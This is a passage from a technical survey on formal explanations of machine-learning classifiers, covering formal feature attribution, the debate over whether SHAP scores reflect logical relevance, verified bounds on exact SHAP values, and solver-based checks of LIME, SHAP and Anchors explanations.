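The method switched after 107 seconds on average. Across all instances, it took 8% longer to finish than aiming at abductive explanations from the start, but it usually had better estimates in the first minutes. For the headlines, however, aiming at abductive explanations gave better estimates from the beginning. The average headline had only 488 contrastive explanations but 12,542 abductive ones, so extracting the abductive ones by deletion was especially wasteful.

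Another option is to find the necessary features first, with one query each, and then aim at abductive explanations. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, tested this on finite automata, simple machines that read a word symbol by symbol and accept or reject it. Runs that finished within ten minutes averaged 19 seconds with this first step, 22 without it, and 24 when aiming at contrastive explanations. Aiming at contrastive explanations still worked better on the hardest cases, so no single target is best for every problem.

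### Neural networks and groups of similar instances

For neural networks, each query is much harder. FaVeX, one of the fastest methods described earlier, took 14 seconds to find one explanation for a CIFAR-10 network with 100 ReLUs. At that speed, 10,000 explanations would take about 39 hours. If some checks time out, the rules may also not be minimal, so a feature with an estimate above 0 might be irrelevant.

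*Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* reports weighted FFA, computed with MARCO and the verifier Marabou, for networks with two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs. With only 10 features, listing all the explanations of one instance took 183 seconds on average. The standard deviation was 1,384 seconds, so a few instances took far longer than the rest.

The paper's main proposal is to explain a group of similar instances together, such as patients with similar records and the same predicted diagnosis. The method averages the instances and looks for rules that hold near this average. Each fixed feature may vary by up to δ times its standard deviation within the group, and the free features can take any value. The method then computes weighted FFA from these group rules.

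The table shows how well the resulting rankings agree with the rankings for the individual instances, where 1 is perfect agreement. The second column is for the slower alternative, which computes weighted FFA for each instance and averages the results.

| Data | Every instance separately | Group, δ = 0 | Group, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Glass | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
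| Leaf | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Parkinson's | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Wine | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Synthetic | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The group method's rankings were about as good as the slower method's, but the slower method had smaller errors in the FFA values on all six. For groups of 10 instances, the group method was about ten times as fast, roughly as expected from analysing one point instead of ten.

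Allowing the fixed features to vary made little difference. The rankings were about as good with δ = 0, where the method computes the ordinary weighted FFA of the average instance. The results are therefore mainly evidence that an average instance can represent its group for ranking features. The instances differed from the average by more than the rules allowed, so a group rule isn't guaranteed to hold for every patient in the group.

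### Should every rule count equally?

FFA counts every abductive explanation equally, so it can give high importance to features that the classifier doesn't use. In Cooper and Amgoud's example from earlier, a classifier copies the last of 11 features, but a constraint makes any five of the other ten an explanation too, so there are 253 explanations. The last feature occurs in only one of them, so its FFA is 0.4%. Each of the other ten occurs in 126, so its FFA is about 50%. Weighted FFA still gives each of them about 25 times as much importance as the last feature. Cooper and Amgoud's coverage test would discard the 252 extra rules, but it takes a lot of computation.

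Cuartas Granada and colleagues give a milder example. An automaton checks whether a path of 13 moves leads through a maze, and it rejects a particular path. This rejection has eight abductive explanations. One contains only the last move, because no path that ends with this move can reach the exit. The other seven are pairs of earlier moves.

| Move | Explanations that contain it | FFA | Weighted FFA | Responsibility |
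|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.31 | ½ |
| 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.19 | ½ |
| 9 and 10, each | 2 | 0.25 | 0.13 | ½ |
| 13 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 7 and 12, each | 1 | 0.13 | 0.06 | ½ |

Move 13 guarantees the rejection by itself, but it ties for last place by FFA. The last column shows the responsibility index, which Biradar and colleagues propose as an alternative. A feature's index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest abductive explanation that contains it, or 0 if there is none. This index ranks move 13 first but doesn't distinguish between the other moves. In the small network it is (½, ½, ½, 0), so it also doesn't show that x1 is necessary and x2 is not.

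#### What the axioms decide

Biradar and colleagues connect these measures to voting theory. A winning coalition is a group of voters with enough votes to pass a motion, and it is minimal if losing any one member would leave it without enough votes. If features are voters and sufficient sets are winning coalitions, then abductive explanations are the minimal winning coalitions. The Holler–Packel index counts how many minimal winning coalitions a voter belongs to. The Deegan–Packel index instead splits one point equally among the members of each minimal winning coalition. Dividing these indices by the number of explanations gives FFA and weighted FFA, respectively.

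The paper then asks which measures satisfy four requirements:

- A feature that occurs in no explanation scores 0.
- Reordering the features doesn't change their scores.
- A feature's score depends only on the explanations that contain it, and it never falls if that collection gains members.
- The scores add up to a specified total.

If the total is the number of explanations, only the Deegan–Packel index qualifies. If it is the combined length of all the explanations, only the Holler–Packel index does. The first three requirements are the same in both cases, so the choice between equal and length-weighted rules comes down to the choice of total. The axioms give no reason to prefer one total to the other. (The responsibility index satisfies a different set of requirements.)

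Biradar and colleagues also prove that no measure can satisfy the first three requirements if its scores must always add up to 1. Weighted FFA scores do add up to 1, so the measure must break one of them. In the loan example, removing the rule about the bank balance would leave two explanations instead of three. The credit score's weighted FFA would then rise from ⅓ to ½, although the only explanation that contains it would not change. FFA changes in the same way. Both can still be used to rank the features of one instance, because every score has the same divisor. But if a feature's score differs between two instances, the difference may come entirely from other features' rules.

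The choice between FFA and its weighted version may matter little in practice. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey found that the two gave almost identical results on their boosted trees after rescaling. The responsibility index differs more. Biradar and colleagues built a classifier that predicts a defendant's risk score from race alone for realistic inputs and from two unrelated features for unrealistic ones. The responsibility index ranked race first for 92% of defendants, compared with 85% for each of the other two indices. But it also ranked each of the unrelated features first, usually in a tie, for 60% of defendants, compared with 16% for the others.

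## Shapley values and logical relevance

FFA counts how often each feature appears in the rules. SHAP, the best-known attribution method, is based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players. The two methods can give different answers about which features matter at all, and researchers have argued since 2023 about whether this is a fault in SHAP.

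### The formula and the value function

A value function w gives every set S of features a worth w(S). With m features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! · (m − |S| − 1)! / m!) · (w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S))

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. The difference at the end is what i adds to S. The fraction in front is the probability that, if the features arrive in random order, exactly those in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore what i adds on average over all orders, and the values of all the features add up to the worth of the full set minus that of the empty set.

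The formula works for any w. SHAP normally uses the expected output when the features in S have the instance's values:

w(S) = E[f(x) | xi = vi for every i in S]

Here f is the number to explain, such as a class's score, or 1 for the predicted class and 0 for any other.

### Where the scores and the rules disagree

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) showed that SHAP can give weight to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones, even if the scores are exact. An irrelevant feature can get weight even in a function of two features. Let f be "a or b", with each input equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the instance be a = 1, b = 0. The output is 1, and the only abductive explanation is {a}, so b is irrelevant, but its exact SHAP score is not zero.

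| Known values | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| a = 1 | 1 |
| b = 0 | 1/2 |
| a = 1 and b = 0 | 1 |

Each feature comes first in half the orders. The score of a is ½·(1 − ¾) + ½·(1 − ½) = 3/8. The score of b is ½·(½ − ¾) + ½·(1 − 1) = −1/8, although no rule needs b.

An example classifier from Huang and Marques-Silva shows both problems. It has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each of which is 0 or 1, and it outputs x2 if x1 is 1 and x3 if x1 is 0.

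| Instance | Output | Abductive explanations | SHAP scores of x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | {x1, x2}, {x2, x3} | 0, 3/8, 1/8 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | {x1, x2} | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 |

For the first instance, x1 is relevant but has a Shapley value of 0. Learning that x1 = 1 raises the expected output from ¾ to 1 if only x2 is known, and lowers it from ¾ to ½ if only x3 is known. These two effects have equal weight and cancel out. In the other orders, learning x1 does not change the expected output. For the second instance, x3 is irrelevant but has a Shapley value of 1/8.

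*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a more extreme case. Its model outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it outputs 3/2 when x2 = 1 and −1/2 when x2 = 0. At the instance (1, 1), fixing x1 guarantees the output, so x2 is irrelevant, but x1 scores 0 and x2 scores ¼. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to Lipschitz-continuous models. Their output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, so sudden jumps in the output are not the cause of the misleading scores.

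The extreme case depends on the function f that SHAP is applied to. If f is 1 when the model outputs exactly 1 and 0 otherwise, the scores become ½ for x1 and 0 for x2, which agrees with the rules. With such an f, a feature that guarantees the prediction by itself always has a positive score, because fixing it raises the expected value to the maximum. The milder disagreements in the "or" example and the three-input classifier remain.

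### Different questions about importance

Defenders of SHAP can reply that −1/8 correctly answers a different question. SHAP measures how far a feature's value moves the expected output, while logical relevance concerns which features are needed to guarantee the output. Learning that b = 0 lowers the probability of an output of 1 from ¾ to ½, so someone who wants to know which feature values counted for and against a prediction may well want b to have a negative score.

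Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) support this kind of reply with a general framework in *Null importance*. They define several ways for a feature to be irrelevant: it may have no effect on the function's output, either everywhere or only near one input; it may add no information about the outcome; leaving it out may not worsen predictions; or changing it may have no causal effect. They don't consider any one definition universally correct. In the "or" example, the function depends on b, because b determines the output when a = 0. But at the instance, changing b alone has no effect.

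Shapley's formula gives a unique answer only after someone chooses a value function, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They describe two alternatives to the conditional expectation above. The marginal version fills in the missing features from a reference distribution, regardless of the known ones, and the other version uses a single reference input.

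The conditional and marginal versions agree if the features are independent, but can differ sharply otherwise. Suppose a network outputs a and ignores b, but b always equals a in the data, and each value is equally common. At (1, 1), the conditional version assigns ¼ to both features, because knowing b reveals a. The marginal version assigns ½ to a and 0 to b.

The small network shows how much Shapley values depend on the choice of output and distribution. The instance is again (1, 1, 1, 1), and the inputs are independent.

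| What SHAP explains | Inputs | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0 or 1, equally likely | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Score | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/10 |
| Score | spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/10 |

In the last row, x4 ranks above x2 and x3, although only x2 and x3 are relevant to the class. The ranking reflects x4's effect on the score, but a reader who takes it as an explanation of the "yes" would draw the wrong conclusion about which features guarantee that answer.

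Critics of SHAP answer that logical irrelevance is a strong condition. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out that an irrelevant feature is in no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, and in no minimal set whose change can alter it. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds that this notion of relevance follows one used in logic-based abduction since the 1990s.

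The counterexamples are simple calculations showing that a feature can have a SHAP score of 0 and still be needed for the guarantee. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes further and calls Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". That conclusion follows only if importance has to mean logical relevance, which the examples can't establish.

### A value function based on sufficiency

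The critics' repair keeps Shapley's formula and replaces the expected output. Létoffé and colleagues define

w(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise

and call the resulting Shapley values corrected SHAP scores. In any order of arrival, exactly one feature turns the set from insufficient to sufficient. A feature's corrected score is the share of orders in which it is that feature.

In the small network, a set is sufficient if it contains x1 and either x2 or x3. x1 completes a sufficient set unless it comes before both x2 and x3, so its score is 2/3. x2 completes one only if it comes after x1 and before x3, which happens in 1/6 of the orders, and by symmetry x3 also scores 1/6. The corrected scores are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0). They are the same for binary and continuous inputs because the sufficient sets are the same, and they don't require choosing a probability distribution. In the "or" example,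 the scores are 1 for a and 0 for b.

The score is 0 exactly when a feature is irrelevant. An irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so it contributes nothing, whatever order the features are added in. A relevant feature does so in at least one order, and since no contribution is negative, its score is positive. Biradar and colleagues note that FFA and the other measures based on abductive explanations also meet this requirement, but ordinary SHAP does not.

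Létoffé and colleagues also want the scores to work for classes that aren't numbers and to stay the same if someone relabels the other classes. One of their examples has the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7, and SHAP averages these labels as if they were quantities. Replacing 7 with 70 would change the SHAP scores but not the corrected ones. In practice, it is easy to avoid this problem by explaining the score of one class, as Sarpong and Commey do.

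The corrected scores also lose information. They are never negative, so they can't show that b = 0 counted against the prediction. Sufficiency is all or nothing, so a set that preserves the class for 99.9% of inputs gets the same value as the empty set. If every feature has to stay fixed to preserve the class, all the features get the same score, however much their effects differ.

Corrected SHAP scores are also hard to compute. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that value functions with the desired properties are at least as hard to compute as the usual one. For ReLU networks, an exact corrected score would reveal whether a feature is relevant, and deciding relevance can be as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ, as shown in the previous section.

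One can estimate the scores by sampling random orders of the features and using a solver to find which feature completes the set in each order. For a 784-pixel image, binary search would find that feature in about ten queries, so thousands of orders would require tens of thousands of queries.

#### Tests of the corrected scores

*The Explanation Game* (2025) presents nuSHAP, a prototype that estimates corrected scores. For complex models, nuSHAP avoids the solver by checking sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if every sampled input that agrees with the instance on that set gets the same class. This is fast but doesn't prove that the set is sufficient for the model.

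Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP tool, using the same samples for nuSHAP that SHAP had drawn. They compared the five highest-ranked features from each using rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of the list. Identical top fives score about 0.97 with their settings, and lists with nothing in common score 0. They ranked SHAP's features both by signed score and by absolute value, and the ranges below cover both rankings.

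| Model | Data | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 2 tabular datasets | 0.69–0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 2 tabular datasets | 0.31–0.53 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3 tabular datasets | 0.19–0.42 |
| Boosted trees | 3 tabular datasets | 0.05–0.43 |
| Convolutional network | MNIST | 0.00 |

The paper reports "essentially no correlation" between the two tools, which fits the MNIST result but not the decision tree results. Overlap also depends on the number of features. It was highest on the iris data, which has only four features, so even two random rankings would overlap by about 0.4 on average. With hundreds of pixels, random rankings would hardly overlap.

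The test shows that the choice of value function often changes which features rank highest. It can't establish which ranking is better, because nuSHAP and SHAP estimate different quantities. On MNIST, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average and SHAP took 281, but SHAP was faster on several of the small datasets.

### Errors of estimation

The dispute so far concerns exact scores. The SHAP tool usually returns estimates, which can be wrong even if one accepts its value function. Huang and Marques-Silva began their work by comparing the tool's scores with exact Shapley values for Boolean circuits. The scores essentially never matched, and the rankings almost never did.

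Estimates can also change from one run to the next. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026) gives an example in which a network confidently rejects a loan application. SHAP's top three features are the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, but savings, the checking account and credit history in another run on the same network and application. Such changes were widespread across four datasets and several kinds of model, even for confident predictions. The top features could change even when the two sets of scores were close, so a low average error doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

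Much of this variation comes from the background sample, the rows of data that SHAP uses to fill in missing features. Hwang and colleagues used 100 rows, as SHAP's own tutorials often do. Replacing random rows with a few cluster centres made the results more stable, but they could still differ sharply from the results for the full training data, because the cluster centres define a different distribution and therefore a different value function.

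More computation can reduce estimation errors, but it can't settle the dispute over definition, because even a perfect estimator would still give b a score of −1/8.

### Proving bounds on exact SHAP values

Calculating a SHAP value directly means evaluating the network for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each feature. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, use neural network verification to avoid checking each set separately. Their method, VeriSHAP, returns a lower and an upper bound that provably enclose the exact value, and it can keep narrowing them until they meet. It uses the marginal value function. For one feature i, it works as follows:

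1. Put all the sets that don't contain i into one group, called a branch.
2. Compute bounds on how much i can add to any set in the branch.
3. Multiply these bounds by the branch's share of the weight in Shapley's formula, and add up the results for all branches.
4. If the total bounds are too far apart, pick a branch and another feature j, and split the branch into the sets with j and those without it. Return to step 2.

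The method can calculate a branch's weight without listing its sets. If the branch requires r features to be present and fixes the status of s features in total, the weight is 1/((s + 1) · C(s, r)), where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from s.

Step 2 uses the linear bounds described earlier. VeriSHAP gives each feature a switch that is 1 for the instance's value and 0 for the background value. It then lets undecided switches take any value between 0 and 1, so one calculation covers every set in the branch. The bounds stay valid because this range includes both actual settings, 0 and 1.

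The small network needs only one split. Suppose missing features are 0, and we want the SHAP value of x2 for the network's score. x2 adds 1 to the score if x3 is missing and nothing if x3 is present. The first branch contains all eight sets without x2, so the bounds are 0 and 1. Splitting on x3 gives two branches, each with a weight of ½. x2 always adds 1 in the branch where x3 is missing and 0 in the branch where it is present, so the SHAP value is exactly ½. The method computes bounds for three branches, counting the first, instead of checking all eight sets.

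This works because ReLU networks are linear within regions. Once a branch lies inside a region where i's contribution is linear, the bounds are usually tight or nearly so. For a fully linear model, they meet without any split. But in the worst case, the method still has to separate every set. The full version of VeriSHAP bounds w(S) itself so that features can share branches, and it splits thousands of branches at a time on a GPU.

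#### Network sizes and tightness

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, an optimised program that lists every set. They explained ten inputs per dataset, with 100 background rows and a limit of 600 seconds. The table gives median times. "Within 10%" means the midpoint of the bounds is off by at most 10% of the network's output.

| Data | Features | Hidden neurons | ExactSHAP | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
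|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | out of memory | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | 192 | out of memory | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | 64 | out of memory | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel plates | 27 | 16 | out of memory | 37 s | 322 s | not finished |
| Annealing | 38 | 64 | out of memory | 269 s | not finished | not finished |
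| Sonar | 60 | 64 | out of memory | 13 s | not finished | not finished |

ExactSHAP is faster than VeriSHAP for up to 20 features, but runs out of memory beyond that. VeriSHAP gave exact values for up to 25 features, or about 33 million sets of features. It did not reach even the 10% level on three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features.

Bounds within 10% of the network's output could be too loose to rank most features. If 60 scores add up to roughly that output, they average less than 2% of it. A longer run on one Sonar input narrowed the error to about 1.1% of the output in 400 seconds, which is still more than half of that average.

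Boetius and colleagues trained networks with between 1 and 32,768 hidden neurons on the mushroom data and found that the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. Most of these networks were equally accurate and probably had similar decision boundaries, so this scaling may not hold for harder tasks.

VeriSHAP also computed exact values for a convolutional MNIST network in 34 seconds, after dividing the image into an 8 by 8 grid of squares. The 64 squares have more than 10¹⁹ subsets, but the verifier found that w was constant across many of them. Missing squares were black in this test, and much of a digit image is black already, which probably made the task unusually easy.

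Exact Shapley values make it possible to measure the errors of faster estimators on real networks. On the three datasets tested, neither KernelSHAP, a standard estimator, nor the newer TreeMSR could match VeriSHAP's accuracy within the available GPU memory. A single estimate was much faster than VeriSHAP but came with no measure of its error. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to measure the spread took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, while VeriSHAP computed the exact values in 25 seconds.

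Users can also tell early whether a network will be difficult. Across the tabular networks, the width of the first bounds had a correlation of 0.956, on logarithmic scales, with the number of branches VeriSHAP needed to get within 10%.

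## Comparison with gradient-based and perturbation-based attribution

Like SHAP, gradients, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and LIME can disagree with the rules. They all measure changes in the network's output, and a feature can change the score without being needed to guarantee the class. The small network is simple enough to work out the attributions each method gives.

### The small network under each method

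The instance is again (1, 1, 1, 1), with a score of 0.7 and the abductive explanations {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Occlusion, replacing one input with 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of all zeros | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of all 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| FFA | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

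At the instance, x2 + x3 is 2, so both ReLUs are on. A small change in x2 changes both by the same amount, and the network subtracts one from the other, so the gradient with respect to x2 is 0. Occlusion makes a bigger change by setting x2 to 0, which lowers the sum to 1. The two ReLU terms together still contribute their full amount there, so occlusion also gives x2 an attribution of 0.

Both methods change one input at a time and keep the others at the instance's values. Since x2 and x3 can substitute for each other, changing only one of them has no effect. Nothing substitutes for x4, so both methods measure all of its small effect and rank it above x2 and x3. But changing x4 only lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.5, which is still a "yes", and no contrastive explanation includes it. A rule made from the two highest-ranked inputs, {x1, x4}, fails when x2 and x3 are both 0.

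Integrated Gradients avoids this problem because it also uses gradients at inputs far from the instance. On the straight line from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1, 1), only the first ReLU is on for the first half, and the gradient for x2 is 1. Both are on for the second half, and the gradient is 0. The average gradient is 0.5, and x2 differs from its baseline value by 1, so its attribution is 0.5. The four attributions add up to 3.2, which is the difference between the instance's score of 0.7 and the baseline's −2.5. This property is called completeness. The occlusion values add up to 2.2 because they leave out the 1 that x2 and x3 contribute together.

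The result depends on the baseline. If every input starts at 0.5, the sum x2 + x3 starts at 1 and the gradient for x2 is 0 along the rest of the line, so x4 again ranks above x2 and x3. Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Symbolic Methods Using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation*, point out another weakness, which is that a feature already at its baseline value always gets 0, however important it is. For the instance (0, 0, 0, 0), which is a "no", a zero baseline gives 0 to every input, although {x1} and {x2, x3} are both abductive explanations. If the baseline is a black image, the black background of a handwritten digit also gets 0, although VeriX's rules for digits often have to fix background pixels.

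LIME's results fall between those of occlusion and Integrated Gradients. If LIME uses all 16 copies of the instance that can be made by setting inputs to 0, and weights them equally, the best linear fit has coefficients 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Giving more weight to copies close to the instance lowers the coefficients of x2 and x3, because those copies usually leave at least one of the two on. As the neighbourhood narrows, the results approach those of occlusion, and the coefficient of x4 eventually exceeds those of x2 and x3.

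Such disagreements are common in practice too. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### What the scores report that rules omit

Attribution scores show how much a feature affects the output and in which direction. If a bank used the small network's score to set an interest rate, an applicant would want to know that x4 contributes 0.2. The rule for {x1, x2} omits x4 because the class is "yes" with or without it. A rule with a numeric tolerance can show that x4 matters to the score, but not how much.

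Direction matters most when some features count against the prediction. The input (0, 1, 1, 1) is a "no" with a score of −1.3, and its only abductive explanation is {x1}. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 to the other three inputs, so they raised the score towards "yes". The gradient for x1 is 2, so raising x1 by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.2. A contrastive explanation also identifies x1 as the input to change, but it doesn't include how fast the score changes with x1.

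The gradient is exact only while the same ReLUs stay active. At (1, 1, 1, 1), it correctly predicts the effect of any change that keeps x2 + x3 above 1. But it also predicts that setting x2 and x3 to 0 would leave the output unchanged, when the output would actually change by 1.

### VeriX against Anchors and LIME

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX, which uses a verifier to free pixels one by one, with Anchors and LIME on images. The table shows the average size of an explanation and the average time to generate one.

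| Method | MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 180.6 pixels, 175 s | 357.0 pixels, 854 s |
| Anchors | 494.9 pixels, 13 s | 557.7 pixels, 26 s |
| LIME | 432.8 pixels, 9 s | 452.9 pixels, 8 s |

VeriX's explanations were the smallest, but they took 13 times as long to generate as those of Anchors on MNIST and 33 times as long on traffic signs. Anchors' explanations are larger partly because it divides an image into segments and keeps or drops whole segments, so it can't drop a single unneeded pixel. In one photograph of a "keep right" sign, strong light in the background distorted the segments, and the anchor included an area outside the sign.

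They also tested whether anchors preserve the class when the other pixels change. For 100 images from each dataset, they kept the anchor's pixels and replaced the rest with pixels from other images in the dataset. The table shows how many of the 100 anchors preserved the class in every trial.

| Overlays per anchor | MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 72 |
| 100 | 52 | 23 |
| 500 | 40 | 16 |
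| 1,000 | 37 | 15 |

With one overlay, the network classified a "keep right" sign as a "yield" sign with 99.92% confidence. The results show that most anchors do not guarantee the class, but Anchors is only meant to find features that make the class very likely to stay the same. An anchor that holds for 99.9% of overlays has a 37% chance of holding for 1,000 in a row. The failures after ten overlays are also consistent with a fairly high success rate, since an anchor that holds 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten.

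Wu and colleagues list VeriX as 100% robust in the same comparison, but its proof covers different inputs. It allows each free pixel to change by up to 5% of its range on MNIST and 0.5% on traffic signs, while an overlay can turn a black pixel white. The small network shows why this matters. Within a radius of 0.4, {x1} is sufficient, but replacing the other inputs with those of (0, 0, 0, 0) gives a score of −0.5. VeriX's explanations might also fail on overlays, and they leave about 600 of the 784 MNIST pixels free, so many of them probably would. The experiment therefore doesn't establish which method's pixels preserve the class better when the rest of the image is replaced. (Wu and colleagues left LIME out of the overlay test because robustness isn't its main aim.)

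### Checking heuristic explanations with a solver

If a heuristic explanation is a set of features, a solver can determine with one query whether the set is sufficient. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) did this for boosted trees in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, with a tool called XPlainer.

Their introductory example is a model that sorts animals into seven classes and labels a pit viper a reptile. Anchors explains this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad has none of these either, but the model labels it an amphibian. The toad is in the original dataset, so this counterexample isn't an artificial combination of features. The explanation also includes hair and teeth, which the model doesn't use.

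If a set fails the check, XPlainer repairs it by running deletion, trying the features outside the set first to keep as much of the original explanation as it can. For the pit viper, the repaired rule is no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. It keeps two of the anchor's four features and adds four. If a set passes, XPlainer runs deletion on the set itself to see whether it can be shorter.

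The main experiment used five datasets with between 778 and 5,579 distinct instances. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) later added results for SHAP. The table shows how many explanations were insufficient, then the average sizes of the anchors and of XPlainer's minimal sets.

| Data | LIME | Anchors | SHAP | Anchor size | Minimal sufficient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
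| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

LIME ranks features and must be given the number to report, so the researchers used the size of an abductive explanation that XPlainer had already found. A sufficient set of that size therefore always existed, but LIME usually picked a different set. The anchors failed mainly where they contained far too few features. On the lending data, one or two features normally determine the prediction, and all three methods did far better.

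Some of the sufficient explanations were longer than necessary. On the German credit data, 37% of SHAP's explanations were sufficient but too long, and the other 63% were insufficient.

For these models, the check averaged 0.05 to 0.17 seconds on four datasets, less time than Anchors needed to produce the explanation. On German credit, it took 1.33 seconds, and repairs took about 8 seconds. For a large neural network, even a single query can time out.

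These failure rates cover the whole feature space, and a single counterexample counts as a failure, however rare or unrealistic. None of the three methods is guaranteed to pass that test. The rates are a good reason not to treat the methods' output as a guarantee, but they don't measure how common counterexamples are for a given explanation.

#### Counting the exceptions

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measure how often an anchor fails. Anchors reports an estimate of its own precision, the share of inputs matching the anchor that get the same class. For a binarized neural network, which has an exact Boolean encoding, this share is a ratio of two counts:

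precision = (matching inputs with the predicted class) / (all matching inputs)

Exact counting is too slow even for small networks, so the method uses an approximate counter, ApproxMC. It repeatedly adds random constraints that each cut the number of solutions roughly in half. When few enough solutions remain to count, it doubles that number once for each constraint added. For example, if 30 solutions remain after ten constraints, the estimated total is 30 × 2¹⁰, or about 31,000.

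They used networks with about 25 neurons per layer and anchors that claimed a precision of around 0.99. Ignatiev gives the averages over 300 samples:

| Data | Anchors' estimate | Counted, all inputs | Counted, near the instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Lending | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Recidivism | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

On the adult income data, an anchor with a stated exception rate of 1% had an actual rate of about 33% over the whole feature space. Limiting the count to a neighbourhood of the instance reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it. The counter's formal guarantee allows errors of up to 80% at its standard settings, but the typical error in earlier tests was about 4%.

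The remaining gap may not be an estimation error, because the two figures average over different inputs. The counter gives every combination of feature values equal weight, while Anchors samples from a distribution based on the data. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) evaluates anchors under a probability model learned from the data. On MNIST images, the anchors' probability of preserving the class was still much lower than the 0.95 target. Anchors' confidence therefore seems too high under more realistic distributions as well, at least on these images.

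Counting has improved since then. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a version of ApproxMC that handles the network's constraints directly, without the helper variables of a plain SAT encoding, and produces certificates that a separate program can check.

### LIME and SHAP against FFA

LIME and SHAP give every feature a score, but testing a set for sufficiency uses little of that information. Yu and colleagues compared the scores with FFA, the share of abductive explanations that contain a feature. They took the scores' absolute values, rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1, and measured the total difference from FFA over all features. They also compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, where values near 0 mean that two rankings are unrelated.

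On 11 tabular datasets with boosted trees, tau ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP. Both rankings were therefore nearly unrelated to FFA's on most datasets. The total difference ranged from about 1.4 to 5.1 for models with at most 15 features.

On images, the two methods differed more from each other. The table gives tau for each method and for an FFA estimate after ten seconds, measured against exact FFA for the small images and a two-hour estimate for the full-size ones.

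| Images | LIME | SHAP | FFA after 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10, digits 1 and 3 | −0.15 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 10 × 10, digits 1 and 7 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 10 × 10, chest X-rays | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| 28 × 28, digits 1 and 3 | −0.80 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 28 × 28, digits 1 and 7 | −0.79 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 28 × 28, chest X-rays | −0.66 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

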